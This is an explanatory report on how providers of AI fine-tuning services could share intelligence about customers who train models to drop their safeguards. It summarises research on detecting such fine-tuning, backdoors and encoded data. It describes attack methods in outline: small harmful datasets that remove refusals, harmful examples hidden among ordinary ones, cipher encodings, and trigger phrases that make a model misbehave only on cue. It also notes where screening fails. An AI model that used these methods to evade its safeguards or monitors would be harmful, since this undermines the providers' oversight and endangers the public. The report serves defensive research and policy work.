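# Sharing threat intelligence about malicious fine-tuning across AI providers

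## Fine-tuning services and the case for sharing

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Several large companies sell it as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains a model on them and hosts the result. Most customers want a model for routine work, such as sorting support tickets or writing in the house style, but a few want one that no longer refuses to help with crime. A company that catches such a customer can close the account, but the customer can still open another one with a competitor.

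Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods. To share it, providers of fine-tuning services would tell each other whom they removed, what the training data looked like and how the abuse worked. Parts of such an exchange exist for AI misuse in general, but one focused on fine-tuning is still mostly a proposal.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer initially sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues that training with far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants, and training adjusts the parameters so that the model's answers come closer to the examples. According to Google Cloud, a typical dataset contains hundreds to thousands of examples.

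In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of example answers. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score well. A few dozen prompts can be enough. Reading the training file may not reveal abuse, because the prompts can look ordinary while the harmful aim is in the scoring rule.

Many services leave the model's original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, most often with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The file that holds the added parameters, called an adapter, changes the model's behaviour only when the provider loads it on top of the original model.

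### One job from sign-up to use

Customers need an account to start a fine-tuning job. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, requires a subscription to the company's cloud, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The subscription is free to create, but Microsoft charges by the hour to host a tuned model. By the time a model is in use, the provider usually has a name, a payment method and the network addresses the customer connects from.

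The customer then uploads a file of examples, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

Some providers screen a customer's training file before fine-tuning a model on it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for models of the GPT-4 generation, describes an automatic check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If any of it exceeds a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft charges nothing. OpenAI also rejects files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer complained of an "unsafe training file" error on data that the customer called clean and fully compliant. This is only one customer's account, but such mistakes would do more harm if other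 companies also acted on the rejection. Screening also misses some attacks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) collected eight that basic content moderation of the dataset does not catch.

Training takes minutes to hours, and then the provider may test the result. OpenAI checks the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts, and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and withholds it on similar grounds.

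The records these checks leave limit what a provider could share. Microsoft's evaluation saves only the final verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", and no training data. That verdict alone would be of very little use to another company. The uploaded file may remain in the customer's account, but the customer can delete it.

A model that passes gets its own identifier, and the customer sends it prompts over the internet as with any other hosted model. On Microsoft's "serverless" deployments, the customer cannot download the tuned model. Hosting lets the provider monitor how the customer uses the model after training and switch it off, whereas a provider that hands over the adapter for download can no longer see how it is used.

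Google Cloud describes this kind of monitoring for the models it classes as "Advanced AI". Automated tools scan the logs of prompts and responses, authorised employees may examine what the tools flag, and customers can lose access for recurring or severe abuse. Abuse is harder to trace to an individual when the customer is a reseller with many users. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that in November 2026 Google made labels generally available that let resellers attach an anonymised code for each end user to their Gemini calls. Google can then act against one person without cutting off everybody who shares the project.

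### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is winding down at least its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there cannot start, and on 2 July OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to create a new fine-tuning job. Tuned models will keep running until their base models retire, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions.

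Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, on its own timetable. Under a schedule from mid-2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. New customers lost the option to train them when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft (2026) also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only to customers it has approved. The customer base for tuned closed models is not very large. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, reports that "hundreds of customers" were using tuned versions of those two models.

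Google, by contrast, opened supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash to general use on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning does not describe any screening of the training data, so it is unclear whether Google screens it.

The big cloud providers also offer fine-tuning of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Microsoft's list includes versions of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. In *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, announced additions ranging from small Qwen models to gpt-oss-120b. On Bedrock, a separate Amazon service, customers can tune Amazon's own Nova models, several Llamas and one Anthropic model, the 2024 Claude 3 Haiku,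 according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI also sell fine-tuning of open-weight models.

The company that builds a model often does not deal with the customers who fine-tune it. If someone abused a fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon would hold the account and the training file, and Anthropic would have to learn of the abuse from Amazon. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which already accepts no new organisations, so a person it has banned can no longer return under a new name. After January, OpenAI will have no such service for other companies' warnings to protect, but it may still hold records of past abuse that would be useful to those companies. Google, Amazon and the firms that tune open-weight models for anyone who pays have the most to gain from shared warnings.

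### What counts as malicious

Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to remove a model's safeguards or make it serve a harmful use. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described experiments on two then-current models in which ten explicitly harmful examples were enough to override many safeguards. The training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The tuned model became more likely to help with a broad range of harmful requests, including bomb-making and malware, although the researchers had trained it on neither. They concluded that the training had removed a general tendency to refuse and had not taught the model any new harmful skill.

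Ten examples is also the smallest upload that OpenAI and Microsoft accept. Microsoft tells customers that so few examples will not noticeably influence a model's responses. That is reasonable advice for teaching a model a task, but the Stanford result suggests that weakening its refusals can take far fewer examples. The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the figure should not be applied to current services, which test the fine-tuned model as well as the training data.

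Malicious fine-tuning is defined by the customer's purpose because weakened safeguards alone prove little about intent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that harmless training examples can also weaken the safeguards of a model trained to follow instructions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, recognize that users may include harmful examples in a dataset unintentionally. A model trained on old customer-service chats may therefore fail the same test as one that a customer deliberately trained to break its safeguards.

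Li and colleagues use a wider term, "fine-tuning attacks", which also covers outsiders who attack customers by poisoning their training data or publishing malicious adapters for them to download. The malicious fine-tuning that providers would need to share intelligence about is the narrower case in which the customer is the attacker, uploading data through the normal service and observing the results.

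A provider acting alone often doesn't need to decide whether a customer made a model unsafe on purpose. It can refuse to deploy the model, and an honest customer can fix the data and try again. But if the provider gives the customer's name to other companies, it is accusing the customer of doing it deliberately, and a failed safety test is weak evidence of that.

### What each provider cannot see

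Each provider sees only its own customers. Suppose a customer uploads an attack dataset, meaning a set of examples made or used for malicious fine-tuning, and the provider rejects it. If the customer then takes a revised version to a second provider, that provider does not know about the earlier rejection or that the file is a revision of the rejected one.

Both OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which categories a failed job violated, and Microsoft does not bill for the failure. Honest customers need that feedback, but an attacker can also use it to adjust the data before trying another service. Blocked users returning to the same company is a familiar enough problem that OpenAI tells developers who build on its models to stop them from opening new accounts. The claim that rejected customers move on to other companies is inferred from the low cost of another attempt, which doesn't show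 how many do. An attacker may also skip the second service and tune an open-weight model on private hardware, where no provider can see it.

### What providers could tell each other

The stages of a job produce different kinds of information, and providers could share three of them.

When customers sign up and pay, providers collect data that can serve as indicators. An indicator is a piece of data, such as an email address, payment detail or network address, that points to a known abuser or a known case of abuse. Software can check indicators quickly, and a shared ban list would consist of them. However, they also point to particular people, who may be innocent, and a determined attacker can replace most of them.

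When a customer uploads a dataset for fine-tuning, the provider could share a copy with other providers, but the file may contain personal data or material that is itself dangerous. Sharing a hash instead avoids some of these risks. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Two providers can therefore compare hashes to check whether they received the same dataset, without showing each other its contents. However, if the attacker changes even one comma, the hash is completely different. A fingerprint is a code designed to match similar files as well as identical ones.

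Testing, hosted use and the investigation afterwards produce technique descriptions, which explain how an abuse works and how to recognise it without including data on a particular customer. One might begin "Harmful requests disguised as a translation exercise, in a file that is otherwise ordinary". A description can remain useful longer than any single account or file, and it raises fewer privacy questions. But it takes more work for the receiving provider, which must turn it into a working check, and an attacker who obtained it could use it as instructions.

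### Sharing, reporting and response

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit of large AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, generally before any particular event. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority that a qualifying event has happened, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

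One case can involve response, reporting and sharing. If a provider discovers that a customer has fine-tuned a model to write malware, switching the model off is response. Notifying a regulator, if the law requires it, is reporting. Telling other providers how the training file got past screening is sharing, which doesn't have to involve any authority.

The Forum runs a voluntary agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The agreement is not specific to fine-tuning, but a malicious fine-tuning job could plausibly count as a vulnerability or threat, since the Forum's examples include data poisoning, attempts to bypass safeguards and potential threat actors. The Forum mentions fine-tuning only as a remedy, saying that members may use the information they receive to generate training data that closes known safety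 gaps. The pilot includes six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), so it does not cover the specialist firms that tune open-weight models.

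## The traces a malicious fine-tuning job leaves

A provider can warn others only about abuse it has noticed, and whether it notices depends on how the customer prepared the data. Some customers upload openly harmful examples, which ordinary file screening has a fair chance of catching. Others mix a few harmful examples into a large ordinary file, or disguise the data so that each example looks harmless. Most of the research concerns mixed and disguised data.

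A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags. Some studies instead report an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

A trace is also only worth sharing if another company can use it. An email address or payment detail from sign-up is useful to other providers, but most other traces describe a file or a model and are harder to use elsewhere.

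### The uploaded file

OpenAI rejected a customer's fine-tuning file because, according to the error message, either too many examples violated its policies or the file attempted to create outputs that do. The customer posted the message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The customer also reported having run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none. If that is right, OpenAI's screening covers more than the public tool does. Outsiders cannot tell what else it covers, and neither could another provider that learned only of the rejection.

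Screening also stops honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Ayala (2025) described an organisation that wanted to train a model to sort text into categories. Microsoft's check blocked the job because some of the examples were violent, but the organisation said it needed them.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool over eight attack datasets they had reproduced from earlier research. The tool flagged nothing in most of them. The highest counts came from two datasets built on HelpSteer, a harmless public collection in which the tool flags about 11% of examples. One of the two hid 1% harmful examples among ordinary ones, and the tool flagged only ordinary ones. If a provider warned others that 11% of a file had been flagged, the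 warning would fit a harmless file better than most of the attacks.

A pattern in the data is more useful to other providers. If many examples repeat the same odd instruction or use the same encoding, a second provider can look for that in its own uploads. But the same data may do less damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depends heavily on the model, and that some older attacks lost their effect on newer open-weight models. The second provider would have to test the pattern on its own models to learn how serious the threat is.

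### Behaviour during training

Training itself produces evidence, because some examples change the model's parameters more than others. *Antibody*, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, uses this difference. It first prepares the model so that harmful examples have little effect at the start, then gives less weight during training to examples that look harmful. This limits the damage but does not identify attackers, though a provider that ran it could log which examples it suppressed most.

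Providers can also test a model before training ends. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each full pass through the training data, and keeps the last three. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) introduces a check that can run on such copies. It gives the same 10 to 30 prompts to the original model and the tuned one, then takes the difference between their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. It filters out the part of the difference that reflects writing style and scores the rest.

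Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary medical data at shares from 1% to 20% and trained a small Qwen model on each mixture. The check separated these models from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, even at 1%. A method that looked for harm in the models' generated text found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. In a run with 5% harmful data, the check flagged the model at the first checkpoint. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no signal, so the check does not react to just any change in the model.

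These results may not carry over to commercial services. The largest of the four models Parekh tested had about 2 billion parameters. When training changed only a small adapter, as it does on many services, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. One of the other models reached only about 0.82 even when training wasn't limited to an adapter. A company with a different model also can't use the score, because it measures distance from one particular original model, and Parekh had to train a new filter for each model.

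### Answers on safety tests

OpenAI keeps more of its safety test results than Microsoft, which saves only the final verdict. OpenAI's customers can look up how their model did in each category, so OpenAI could in principle share that breakdown. A company that uses different tests and thresholds would still struggle to interpret it.

The results can also be wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reused a dataset and settings that had passed before, but the retrained model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. If OpenAI had already shared the failure with other companies, it would have needed a way to retract it.

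Passing a standard test is weak evidence too, because a malicious model may misbehave only when the customer asks in a particular way. In an example from Egler and colleagues, a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4% of the prompts in a standard test, but to 57% when the tester added a trigger phrase from the training data.

Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditor that reads the training data before it tests the model. The auditor is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide its next step. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and had six tools:

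- viewing single training examples
- getting a summary of the whole file, so that a few harmful lines do not go unnoticed
- putting questions to both the original and the tuned model
- running a standard test of 330 harmful prompts
- running the same test adapted to a suspected attack, for instance with a trigger phrase added
- writing and running Python code, mainly to encode and decode text

The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited 13 models, 20 times each with every set of tools. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were malicious. Two of these had learned to exchange encoded harmful text, two dropped their safeguards when given a particular instruction, and two had learned to write insecure code, one of them only after a trigger phrase. Another was trained on the dataset with 1% harmful examples,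 and the last had learned from number sequences written by a misaligned model. The five harmless models included a general assistant, one trained on protein data and one trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data.

With five of these tools, all except the standard test, it caught 56.2% of the malicious cases at a 1% false positive rate. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

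| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

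The 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% means one false alarm. With the same five tools, allowing no false alarms cuts detection to 6.2%. Removing Python has almost no effect on detection at a 5% false positive rate but cuts it to 4.2% at 1%. One or two harmless audits with high scores can cause changes this large. It seems safe to conclude that the agent caught about half of the malicious cases, but its false positive rate on a real mix of customers is unknown.

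A second agent that read ten earlier audits and then investigated for itself caught 49.4% of malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

Some of the harmless models scored high for understandable reasons. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. The auditor gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. A mistake like this could put a biology company on another provider's watch list. The experiment did not include reinforcement fine-tuning.

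Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since a basic audit cost about $1 and the average training job in the study cost $120. Another provider would learn little from the risk score alone, but the auditor also writes up its evidence. In several cases it correctly explained how the attack worked, which is most of what belongs in a description of the technique. The researchers released the code, so another provider could run the auditor on its own jobs.

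Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter that makes fine-tuned models report what they have learned. They trained it on several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then applied it to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code, which the adapter had never encountered. Another program reduced each model's answers to five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. For seven of the nine models, there was a correct guess in at least one of five runs.

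That figure cannot be compared with the auditing agent's because five guesses were allowed per run. False reports were also common in a related test. The adapter produced reports that a model was hiding its abilities in 33% of answers from two models that were, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that were not. These reports could be valuable leads for a human investigator, but they are too unreliable to support an accusation sent to a competitor.

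### Activations and adapter weights

Encoded data is hard to catch from the text alone, since neither the training file nor the later conversations have to contain a readable harmful sentence. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for this problem. It contains seven attacks, each with its own encoding, and six harmless fine-tuning jobs for uses such as general question answering and protein science. Another 57 harmless jobs each cover one academic subject. The base model was Llama 3.1 70B.

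They compared four monitors:

- OpenAI's moderation tool
- a separate Claude model, which they told to watch for encoded messages
- the tuned model itself, asked to judge whether an input was harmful
- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at one layer

They trained the probe on four of the encodings and held out three. Two of the held-out encodings resembled ones in the training set, and the third belonged to a family that was not in it.

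| Monitor | Unseen encoding, similar to a scrambled alphabet in training | Unseen encoding, hidden in ordinary-looking text | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Each figure is the share of cases a monitor judged correctly. The probe was the only monitor that did well on all seven encodings. The Claude model dropped to 45.8% on another encoding that hides its message in ordinary-looking text. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to avoid it. They also left out two stronger encodings because the model could not learn to write harmful answers in them, and they expect future models to manage more sophisticated ones.

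In a side result, they found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on encoded harm. Adding a single family of encodings to its training improved it dramatically, and each further family helped a little more. So if one provider discovers a new encoding and shares a description of it, others can generate examples and train better probes for their own models without needing the first provider's probe.

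Activations can also show what a model learned, even when no encoded prompts are used. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared the activations of original and tuned models on the first few words of unrelated web text. Across 33 tuned models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the differences pointed to the subject of the training. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at naming the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model. But the traces mostly disappeared when the training data included unrelated text, so the method is likely to be weakest on files that mix a little harmful data into a lot of ordinary data.

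Other detectors inspect the adapter file without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for adapters with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. They computed 20 statistics from each adapter's parameters and trained a simple classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters, half of them backdoored, and this result held for each of three model families.

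The test was small, since a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless adapter in twenty would still get through 50 of them without an error about 8% of the time. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. They trained a separate detector for each model family, and the most informative statistic differed between families.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, studies how to detect adapters that make image models produce child sexual abuse material. The usual test, generating outputs and looking at them, may itself be illegal for these adapters. Their descriptions are little help either. Of 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform, only 21% carried detailed records of their training, and uploaders control what those records say.

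The researchers could not train on real abuse adapters, so they used the age of people in harmless pictures as a stand-in. Their classifier used only the weights to distinguish adapters trained on children's faces from those trained on youths' or adults' faces, with an AUROC of 0.993. It has not been tested on actual abuse adapters. The researchers also needed a separate detector for each base model.

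None of these detectors would help a company with a different base model, so a probe for one of OpenAI's closed models is useless for Gemini. But several providers often host the same open-weight model, so a detector for one Llama version could in principle serve every company that fine-tunes that version. The experiments support this only in part, because they show detectors working across many fine-tuned versions of one model but don't show whether they work across different companies' training set-ups.

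### Later use

Once the customer starts using the model, the prompts and answers can reveal its purpose. AWS runs classifiers that look for harmful content in both, then looks for patterns in the results. It says it may also run the classifiers on models that customers fine-tune in Bedrock. Judging by the moderation tool's results in the CIFR tests, plain-text classifiers probably miss encoded conversations.

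The provider's privacy rules determine how much evidence survives. One version of the AWS documentation describes abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. In the documentation for AWS's European cloud, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances. If nobody can read the conversations, a provider may know that a classifier often flagged the customer's activity but not what the customer was doing.

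The developer of the base model sees even less. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter.

If a provider can read the conversations with the fine-tuned model, repeated harmful requests are much better evidence of intent than a failed safety test, because they show the customer taking advantage of the missing safeguards. A written description of the method would be easier to share than the conversations, and the provider could add the customer's account details if the law allows it.

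In the table below, portability means how useful a trace would be to another provider without access to the first provider's model.

| Trace | Stage | Reliability | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and network details | Sign-up | Identify an account, but say nothing about intent; easy to replace | High |
| Rejection of the training file | Upload | Low: misses disguised data and stops some honest customers | Low without the file or the reason |
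| Pattern in the data, such as an encoding | Upload | Good once known, but the harm depends on the model | Medium to high, as a description |
| Change in activations at an early checkpoint | Training | Perfect on one small model; AUROC 0.82 to 0.86 with a small adapter | Very low |
| Failed safety test | After training | Low: honest customers fail and hidden behaviour passes | Low, because tests and thresholds differ |
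| Auditing agent's findings | After training | About half of malicious cases caught; false positive rate uncertain | Low for the score, high for the written explanation |
| Model's description of its own training | After training | Useful lead, with many false reports | Adapter works for one base model; a confirmed finding travels |
| Probe on activations | Later use | 96.8% to 99.5% on unseen encodings; untested against attackers who adapt | Same base model only |
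| Statistics of the adapter's weights | After training | Near perfect in small tests | Same base model only |
| Harmful prompts and answers | Later use | Strong evidence of intent if readable | High as a description; the text itself is sensitive |

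## Sharing indicators about accounts and banned customers

Account details are the easiest indicators for another provider to use. A shared ban list for fine-tuning customers is only a proposal, but banks and card networks run similar lists. Anthropic already shares indicators about abusive accounts with other companies.

### What an entry could contain

Mastercard runs a database called MATCH of merchants whose payment provider has dropped them. According to *Terminated merchant files*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, an entry includes the business's legal name, address, phone number, tax number and website, and the main owner's name, address, phone number and tax number. It also includes the dates the account opened and closed and a code for the reason it was closed. *Information for Consumers*, from Cifas, a non-profit through which companies share fraud data, describes a British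 database about dishonest staff that can also hold device identifiers and network (IP) addresses.

An AI provider could fill in many of the same fields. It could also add details of the customer's device and browser, such as screen size and language settings, and patterns of behaviour, such as several accounts uploading similar files at the same hour.

A detail is more useful when it is harder for a banned customer to change and fewer innocent people share it. The table lists the details from most to least useful, ordered by judgement rather than measurement.

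| Indicator | Effort to change | Innocent people who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration or tax number | High: needs a new legal entity or a stolen identity | Few, mainly colleagues and co-owners |
| Payment card or bank account | Moderate: needs a new card or someone else's | Few, unless the card is stolen |
| Behaviour across accounts | Moderate: the attacker has to work differently | Unknown; customers with the same software can look alike |
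| Device and browser traits | Moderate: needs another machine or special software | Some to many, as in an office with identical laptops |
| Phone number | Low | Few at a time, but operators reassign numbers |
| Email address | Very low | Almost none |
| Network address | Very low | Many: whole offices, universities and mobile networks |

The indicators at the bottom of the table are cheap to evade. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues got new phone numbers from a free app and changed network addresses with a VPN subscription. With these and one laptop, they checked every US mobile number for an account on the messaging service Signal within a few weeks.

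Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same problem with replacement accounts. AI developers that collected Claude's answers to train their own models bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic linked accounts through correlated network addresses, technical data attached to requests, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

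These were large, well-funded operations, and a lone customer who wants an uncensored model probably won't have thousands of accounts. But providers can link accounts in smaller cases too. If a banned customer returns with a new email address, the provider can still match the card and the timing to the earlier account. Linking accounts can also implicate the wrong people. The 20,000-account network mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so another provider that banned everyone connected to it could have cut off those customers too.

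### From a ban to a match

Suppose a provider closes an account because the customer fine-tuned a model to write phishing emails. To warn other providers, it would first normalise the customer's details, for example by writing email addresses in lower case and reducing phone numbers to digits with a country code. Otherwise, the same phone number written in two ways would produce unrelated hashes. The provider would then hash each detail and submit the hashes with a reason and a level of confidence.

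Providers that share their reasons for banning customers need to define those reasons the same way. Mastercard counts a merchant's disputed payments as excessive if they exceed 1% of its monthly sales and total at least $5,000. In an example from Stripe, a merchant with six disputes among 125 sales meets this threshold. Visa's threshold for its own database is 1,000 disputes and a 1.8% dispute rate, so the same merchant would have far too few disputes to qualify. AI providers would have the same problem with a reason such as "failed a safety test", which each provider could define differently.

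Companies can misapply even a defined code. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a payment firm that listed a merchant for "fraud" when the firm's real concern was bad publicity. The firm later withdrew the listing.

Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set a standard of proof for its main database. A member needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and the evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". The conduct must fit a defined type of case, and the member must normally have refused or ended its own service because of it. A similar rule for fine-tuning would exclude customers whom a provider merely found suspicious, as well as any customer whose only offence was a failed safety test if the provider still served them.

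The receiving provider would hash its own customers' details in the same way and look for matches, ideally at sign-up or before the first training job. A match on both a company number and a card should count for much more than a match on a network address.

Entries also have to expire. Mastercard and Visa keep theirs for five years, and Cifas allows up to six. Those periods might suit a company number, but a network address can pass to a different person within days. Each type of indicator would therefore need its own limit.

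Someone has to correct mistaken entries. According to Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment*, a person who disputes a Cifas record first contacts the member that filed it, and Cifas reviews the complaint if that fails. Only the payment firm that added an entry to MATCH can remove it. An AI provider that withdrew an entry would also have to notify every company that had copied it.

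### Why plain hashing protects little

Hashing works well for a training file because nobody can guess a whole file, but it works poorly for phone numbers. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone who receives a hashed number can hash all of them and see which one matches.

Hagen and colleagues measured how long this takes. They narrowed the world's possible mobile numbers to about 118 billion and hashed them all on one consumer graphics card. It took about 65 seconds with SHA-1 and about 300 seconds with SHA-256, a newer hash function. They could check a million hashes in that one pass. At the SHA-256 rate, ten billion numbers would take about 25 seconds, and newer cards are several times faster.

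Email addresses are harder to enumerate because they vary so much, but a company can hash the addresses it already knows, from its own customer records or from leaked lists, and check for matches. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warn companies not to treat hashed identifiers as anonymous. They cite the counselling service BetterHelp, which the agency accused of sending Facebook the hashed email addresses of people who had sought help, knowing that Facebook would recover the addresses.

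Providers could mix a secret key into every hash. That would stop outsiders who steal the list from recovering the phone numbers, but every member would need the key to check its own customers, so any member could still hash every possible phone number and look for matches. The first provider would then have told its competitors about people who never approached them. If the second provider instead sent its hashed customer list to the first for checking, it would reveal its customer base.

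### Private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI) is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key. Rosulek and Trieu (2021), in *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets*, trace this version to work by Huberman, Franklin and Hogg in 1999.

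Say provider A has a ban list and provider B wants to check its customers against it.

1. Both convert each entry *x* into a number *H(x)* with the same public hash function.
2. A chooses a secret number *a*, raises each of its hashed entries to that power and sends B the results, *H(x)ᵃ*. B does the same with its own entries and a secret number *b*.
3. Each raises the values it received to its own secret power. A's entries become *H(x)ᵃᵇ* and B's become *H(x)ᵇᵃ*.
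4. A returns B's values in their original order. Since the order of the powers makes no difference, a customer on both lists has the same final value on both sides, and B can see which customer it is.

The calculations use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A toy version keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose a banned customer's hash is 3, A's secret is 4 and B's secret is 5. A computes 3⁴ and sends the remainder, 12. B then computes 12⁵ and gets 18. If the same customer is on B's list, B computes 3⁵ and sends 13, and A computes 13⁴ and also gets 18. A different customer with hash 2 would produce 6.

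With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secrets by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that ordinary computers have no known practical way to find the secrets. B can still hash all ten billion phone numbers, but it can't raise them to A's secret power, so it has nothing to compare with the values A sent.

*Asymmetric Private Set Intersection with Applications to Contact Tracing* (Angelou, Benaissa and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a query service. The provider with the ban list raises every entry to its secret power once and shares the results as a compressed list. To check a customer, another provider hashes the customer's detail, raises the hash to a random power to disguise it, and sends it to the first provider. The first provider applies its secret power and returns the value. The second provider then removes its disguise and looks up the result in the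 compressed list. The first provider never learns who the customer is or whether there was a match.

### What it costs and what it leaks

The method requires little computation. Rosulek and Trieu timed the classic version with lists of equal size, on a fast network and a slower one.

| Entries on each side | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.29 MB | About 1 second |
| 65,536 | 4.8 MB | 12 to 18 seconds |
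| About 1 million | 78 MB | 190 to 291 seconds |

A ban list for fine-tuning would probably be at the lower end. A million entries is more than twice what Cifas members file in a year across British banking, retail, insurance and telecoms. The query service of Angelou and colleagues took about three minutes to prepare a list of that size, and then less than half a second of computing to run 1,000 checks.

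Companies already run such systems at scale. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes how Google uses a related protocol to measure whether people who saw an advert later bought the product. On a typical day, Google and a partner ran it about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 entries on each side. One run cost less than a tenth of a US cent.

PSI reveals how long each list is, and it can't stop a company from lying about its own entries. If B fills its "customer list" with every possible phone number, B learns A's entire ban list from the matches. Rosulek and Trieu say PSI offers "no security whatsoever" in that case.

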